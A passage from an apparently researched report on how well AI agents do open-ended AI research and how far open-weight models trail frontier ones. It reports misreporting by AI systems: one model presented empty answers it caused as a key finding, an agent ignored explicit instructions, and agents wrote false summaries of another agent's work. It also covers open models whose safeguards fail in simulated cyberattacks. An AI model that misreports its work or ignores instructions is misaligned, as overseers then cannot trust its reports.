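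Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods. People apparently don't invent much in 40 hours on one GPU, so this result is weak evidence about whether models could. The speedrun is a better comparison because human contestants invented Muon there.

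The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The best of them measured the variation between identical runs at the start, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Fable 5 was careful about noise in the August speedrun, but the rules there included a warning about noise and required eight runs. A model may be able to measure noise and still not do it unprompted.

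### When nobody supplies a score

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published results on tasks relevant to AI research. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurement to tasks that take people much longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the best models' time horizon had doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

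The same report includes tasks that need more judgement, and models were weaker at these than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tested six models, including these two newer ones, and that none had met its standard for employees.

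One of the October failures would be serious in a research lab. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. People make this kind of mistake too, but an experienced researcher would be suspicious of so many empty answers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led by Princeton researchers, ran the hardest test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs and full use of the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and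 rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent did all the engineering without help, and its early ideas were close to those of the human researchers. After that, it made mostly errors of judgement:

- It tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the negative results as real findings.
- It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
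- It spent less than half the money for the model, and stopped with hours to spare, although it knew the paper wasn't good enough.
- It had other AI systems review its drafts dozens of times. They never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.
- It ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit.

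When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, it made nearly all the same errors. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the scores were so low that a somewhat more lenient reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

### Why the tests disagree

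Newer models explain little of the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, meaning it needed only about a fifth more computation than the best expert. The same model was therefore nearly as good as an expert at choosing experiments for a fixed goal, but its papers were far below the standard for a conference.

The agents' success seems to depend on having a fixed goal. In TasteVal, as in the speedrun, each experiment returns a number that the agent can use to judge its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 also lost more than half of its score. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the test didn't measure how much people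 would lose without them.

Training probably widens the gap, because the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. A lab can't easily write a reward for noticing that a research question is dull. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the task was to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

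The tests also set different standards for success. METR's time horizon counts a task as within reach if a model succeeds half the time, but a company that delegates work without checking it needs a much higher rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated those lengths from general benchmark scores, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Still, messy work inside a company is evidently much harder for agents than a well-specified test.

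### Does unwritten know-how slow automated AI R&D?

Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It may go slowly, partly because agents lack what staff learn on the job. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* attributes research taste to long immersion in a community, which leaves people with "intuitions that are hard to write down". In its example, people who work on reinforcement learning know that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning sounds like a good idea but often fails.

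If this argument is right, better models should keep improving at engineering while remaining bad at choosing problems and judging results. More computing power for agents would then help a lab only to the extent that its experienced researchers could direct the agents. Giving an agent the lab's files wouldn't help much, because the files don't contain the researchers' intuitions.

The blog post's example doesn't support its argument well, though, because DeepSeek published this failure in its R1 paper, where an agent can read about it. A lab's internal records contain much more, including failed runs, discussions and every version of the code. They can also contain things that nobody noticed at the time. The laser builders couldn't look up the length of a wire that no one had thought to measure, but a training program stores its settings automatically. The fault in SmolLM3 came to light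 through a comparison with an older model, which an agent could also have made.

When the records lack something, an agent can run an experiment to find it out, as the agents in the speedrun did to work out the effect of GPU noise. But this is practical only when experiments take little compute. The average run in the spring speedrun took 1.4 GPU-hours, while the main run for SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, took 276,480. Agents can't learn by trial and error about problems that appear only in the largest runs, unless the lab is doing those runs anyway and lets the agents read the logs.

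Agents can also pass on what they have learned by copying, which people can't do. Every copy of a model has whatever the model learned in training. What an agent learns during a job is in its notes, and another agent can start from them. Prime Intellect tried this in the spring. Before the agents exchanged notes, Codex's best result was 3,296 steps and Claude's was 3,100. After reading Claude's notes, Codex got to 3,205, still far behind Claude's earlier result, so knowing what had worked for Claude was evidently not enough to reproduce it immediately. Both then started a new session with each other's files and finished almost level, at 3,037 and 3,040, though the extra time must have helped as well.

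Codex wrote everything down, but this tended to keep it working on the same narrow set of ideas. Notes can also pass on mistakes. Claude wrongly claimed that Codex had never repeated its tests with different seeds, and a monitoring agent reported a much worse result for Codex than the true one. An agent that trusted such a summary would start with false beliefs about what had been tried.

If the reply is right, agents should improve noticeably when they get a lab's records, and better training should narrow the gap in judgement even if nobody interviews the staff. Research should also speed up at the labs that use agents most, and there is some evidence that this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusual access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential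 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes this to mean that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

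A doubling of speed doesn't settle the argument. It could come from agents that choose good experiments, or from researchers who choose the experiments themselves and get results much sooner because agents do the coding. In the second case, the researchers' judgement would still limit the pace, though the limit would be higher. METR's conclusion that there is no visible bottleneck counts against the second explanation, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't assess it.

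On the whole, the evidence favours the reply wherever a reliable score is easy to obtain. Two years ago models were far behind experts at choosing experiments, and the best one is now ahead on TasteVal, although the developers of these models had never seen its tasks. Most of that skill must have been learnable from text and training, without working beside an expert. For open-ended research, the argument about unwritten know-how still fits the results better. The reviews identified the problems in the rejected papers, but the agent that wrote them couldn't work out what to do about them, so it didn't fail because someone had kept a secret from it. The Glasgow physicists learned this kind of judgement from a visitor, and a model might learn it from practice, which is how Faraday learned to replicate papers.

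A lab could test how much of its know-how is written down by giving the same model two versions of a research problem that its staff had already solved, one with only the code and one with all the logs and discussions from the months before. If the second version helped a lot, most of the know-how missing from the code would be in the records. If it helped little but a short conversation with a researcher made a difference, the records would be missing something important.

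### What changes for rivals

If more of a lab's know-how is stored in logs and models instead of people's heads, the lab loses little when a researcher resigns. The researcher would also take less knowledge with her, since agents would have run many of the experiments and she might have read only their summaries. A rival that hired her would still gain her judgement about what is worth trying, which is what agents are worst at.

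AI agents could make stolen records more useful, because a rival would depend less on skilled people to interpret them. The agents could read an entire stolen archive and test the unclear parts. Copying an archive is easier to detect than a recruit remembering a method, but one successful copy could convey more than several recruits could.

Anthropic already treats information about its research process as worth protecting. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so rivals know that the approach is working for Anthropic, but not how.

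A rival can get the research skill in a public model without stealing anything. It can pay to use Claude Fable 5, which closed four-fifths of the gap in the speedrun, if the maker's terms allow the intended use. It can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's test. By releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI has in effect given away fairly good experimental skill to anyone with the computers to run it.

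Unlike such a rival, the most advanced labs have internal models that are stronger than the public ones, and records of training runs on a scale that few others can afford. A lab could train its internal models on those records and leave them out of the training data for the models it sells. Thousands of agents inside the company could then use its know-how at once, while customers, and rivals who copied the public model's answers, would see only a little of it.

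## How long a frontier lead lasts

When an open-weight model matches the best closed models of a few months earlier, anyone with the computers to run it can download that level of ability. This delay of a few months is a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread by all routes together, but it may overstate the delay between rival companies. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, according to Epoch AI. A rival can therefore catch up before any open-weight model does.

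### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%, so it can't tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore joined many benchmarks into one long scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It assumes that a model's results follow this formula:

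expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from models' scores. No model has to take every test, because the scores of models that took several tests can be used to compare how hard those tests are. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

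Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty (D) of 145.4. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, where the slope is 0.21. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, the slope is 0.08, so the score should rise only from 39% to 59%.

To turn points into months, one needs to know how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was in the lead:

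162.5 − 157.3 = 5.2 points

5.2 / 14 × 12 = 4.5 months

Another way to estimate the lead is to find when closed models passed Kimi K3's score. GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly lower in early February and GPT-5.4 Pro slightly higher in early March, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each have a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither estimate is precise.

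A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat every other model at designing web pages but did worse on very hard mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think it is a mistake to compare models from all periods on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Linking new benchmarks to old ones, as the index does, partly addresses this problem, but the method still relies on the assumption that one general ability explains the scores.

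### From three months to ten

Epoch AI used the index to estimate how far the best open-weight models trailed on average in October 2025, and again in May 2026. Governments have also run tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from Zhipu AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry measured the same skills for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

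Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The newest estimate is from 3 December, when Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since closed models had reached the same scores.

| Published | What it covers | Lag | Source |
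|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some not public | about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
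| September 2026 | Time horizons | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI changed its method between the two. The gap also grows and shrinks as companies release new models. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for one model, and on the same chart Amazon's Ergo is 177 days behind.

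Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. In May, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The average gap was 8 points, which also comes to almost seven months at 14 points a year, so the four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models.

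The choice of tests matters at least as much. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026 found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag was the time between when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open-weight model first did.

In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the size of the lead depended on the benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model was about level with two-month-old closed models. On CAISI's set, chosen before the results were known, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. It was within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

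Developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Faulty hosting is another possible cause. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose set-up mistakes can lower the scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and first reproduced one of the developer's published scores, so hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's result.

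The estimates for hacking also depend on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short exercises and a nearly seven-month-old one on a long simulated attack. This lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for most of 2025. Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

A lead can look very different in size on a single test. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Barry's combination of several tests puts GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind.

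### What released models don't show

All these estimates start the clock when a company releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for months. The lead inside the labs is therefore:

lead = lag between releases + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its own

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is about as capable, came out on 9 June. Measuring Anthropic's lead from Fable 5's release would therefore miss three and a half months of it. scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic announced.

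Followers also hold models back. Zhipu AI at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models' safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to their holding time. Outsiders don't know how long either group typically holds models, so the size of the correction is uncertain, but Mythos Preview was held back for nearly as long as the four-month lag Epoch AI reports.

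A backward-looking lag measures the age of the closed models that open-weight ones match today, so it can also understate how long the newest closed model will stay ahead, especially after a sudden jump. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Based on the trends at Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview's general ability 6.6 to 12.5 months after its announcement, most likely around the end of 2026.

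### Three ways to make up for less compute

The leading American companies have about ten times as much compute as many of their competitors. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. A method helps close the gap only if it helps the smaller company more, because if both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

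The smaller company could invent better methods. A shortage of compute encourages risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a leader has more to lose from trying an unproven method in a huge training run. DeepSeek's GRPO came from such work. But testing ideas takes compute, which the leaders have more of, and they can also pay more for talented researchers. Google and OpenAI developed large transformer models, the scaling laws that predict how those models improve with size, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that invention gives smaller companies no special advantage and may favour the leaders.

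Copying the leaders' methods saves some research costs. But even a company that learned a new method on the day the leader released its model would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Leaders also read their followers' papers. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. It doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

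Training on a leader's outputs looked the most useful of the three, but even a several-fold reduction in compute wouldn't make up for a tenfold gap. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier, though it says the evidence is limited.

The argument about copying is the weakest part. Know-how flows both ways, but a leader has less to gain from its followers because it already has most of what works. As Epoch AI admits, the economic study measured market value across ordinary firms. A company trying to reproduce one known result is in a different position. Savings can also multiply: if copying halved the compute needed and a rival's outputs cut the remainder to a third, the company would need only a sixth as much, although neither saving alone comes close to tenfold.

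The analysis may underestimate the value of experience. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives skill as the simplest explanation for Zhipu AI's strong results, because its team has been training language models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else.

None of this refutes Epoch AI's conclusion, because a company can stay a few months behind for years. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed roughly constant because the difference in compute has too, but calls this a weak guess.

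### What a tenfold gap should cost in time

A simple calculation gives a much longer lag than the observed one. Take the RAND report's figure for 2012 to 2023, a halving of the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose a leader achieves something today, and a follower has a tenth of the compute. If the follower's compute never grows but it can use every improvement in methods immediately, the wait is:

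8 × log₂(10) = 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

The observed lag is between three and ten months. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can be compared more directly, because CAISI found them about equally capable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it calls speculative, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as many. By the same formula, DeepSeek should have needed 22 months to match GPT-5, but it released V4 Pro eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out.

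Part of the difference is that followers' compute grows as well. DeepSeek used about three times as many operations for V4 Pro as for V3, which it had released 16 months earlier. That is one doubling every 10.3 months, so the gap closes at this combined rate:

1/8 + 1/10.3 = 0.222 doublings a month

3.32 / 0.222 ≈ 15 months

If training on a rival's outputs also cuts the compute needed to a third, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3, or 1.74 doublings. Closing it takes about eight months:

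| What the follower has | Months to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|
| Better methods, at the 2012–2023 rate | 27 |
| Better methods and growing compute | 15 |
| Better methods, growing compute and a rival's outputs | 8 |

Eight months is close to the lag on private tests, but partly by luck. The threefold saving is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", and another company's compute may have grown faster or slower than DeepSeek's.

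Several other things could shorten the lag, or make it look shorter. Leaders use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in total budgets. The first company to achieve a result may also waste compute on unnecessary steps that its followers can skip. Tuning to public tests makes followers look closer than they are.

The eight-month rate may be out of date, because it comes from models released before reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the newer index to estimate progress in methods, and its results are consistent with earlier work. But Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Companies also increased their compute, so better methods don't account for all of the improvement. Still, if the compute needed now halves every four months,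 the figure in the first row of the table falls from 27 months to 13.

The eight-month rate could also be too optimistic for a follower. Epoch AI points out that some inventions, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would gain less from such a method than the leader. In that case, copying and rivals' outputs must explain more of the short lag than the table suggests.

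### Secrecy, chips and open publication

These estimates give companies some reason to restrict access to their models. In the table, access to a rival's outputs shortens the time needed to catch up from 15 months to 8. A leader that hid its models' reasoning, or sold its best model only to customers it trusted, might therefore extend its lead by up to seven months.

Keeping training methods out of papers has not produced leads of several years. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had mostly stopped describing how they trained their leading models by the middle of 2023, yet open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of only three and a half months from then until late 2025. The lag might have been even shorter without that secrecy. The strictest security measures would also slow the leader's own research.

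A lead of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag in hacking skills as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A company that kept its best model entirely to itself would waste that time, because defenders couldn't use the model.

Supporters of export controls on chips can point out that if DeepSeek's compute had stopped growing, the last row of the table would be 14 months instead of 8. Less compute also means fewer experiments, and therefore less of the know-how that papers leave out. Epoch AI thinks the controls are one reason Chinese companies are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. If AI systems take over more of the research, companies with more chips could pull further ahead.

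Chip controls on China may bring only a small, temporary gain. Halving a rival's compute once sets it back by one doubling, or about four and a half months at the combined growth rate. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and China may eventually make enough of its own. A shortage gives these companies a strong reason to find more efficient methods, which they can then use with whatever chips they get. Controls that hold down compute growth for years would matter much more than a single cut.

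The short lag also weakens the case for keeping a method secret. If rivals will probably find the method or a substitute within months, its owner gives up little by publishing it, and outside researchers can check and improve it. AISI notes that open weights also let users run models privately, adapt them and study their safety, and that no company can withdraw them. Open models are also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Mozilla illustrates the benefits of openness with a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

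Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model did much worse than the best closed models. But in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Based on the lags measured so far, open-weight models will probably have most of the hacking skills of today's closed models within a year.

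According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Publishing a method is less risky than publishing weights, because only groups with enough compute to train a model can use the method. A government worried mainly about criminals with little money therefore has more reason to restrict weights than papers. If it is worried about a well-funded foreign laboratory, it also has reason to restrict papers, because the laboratory can pay for training.
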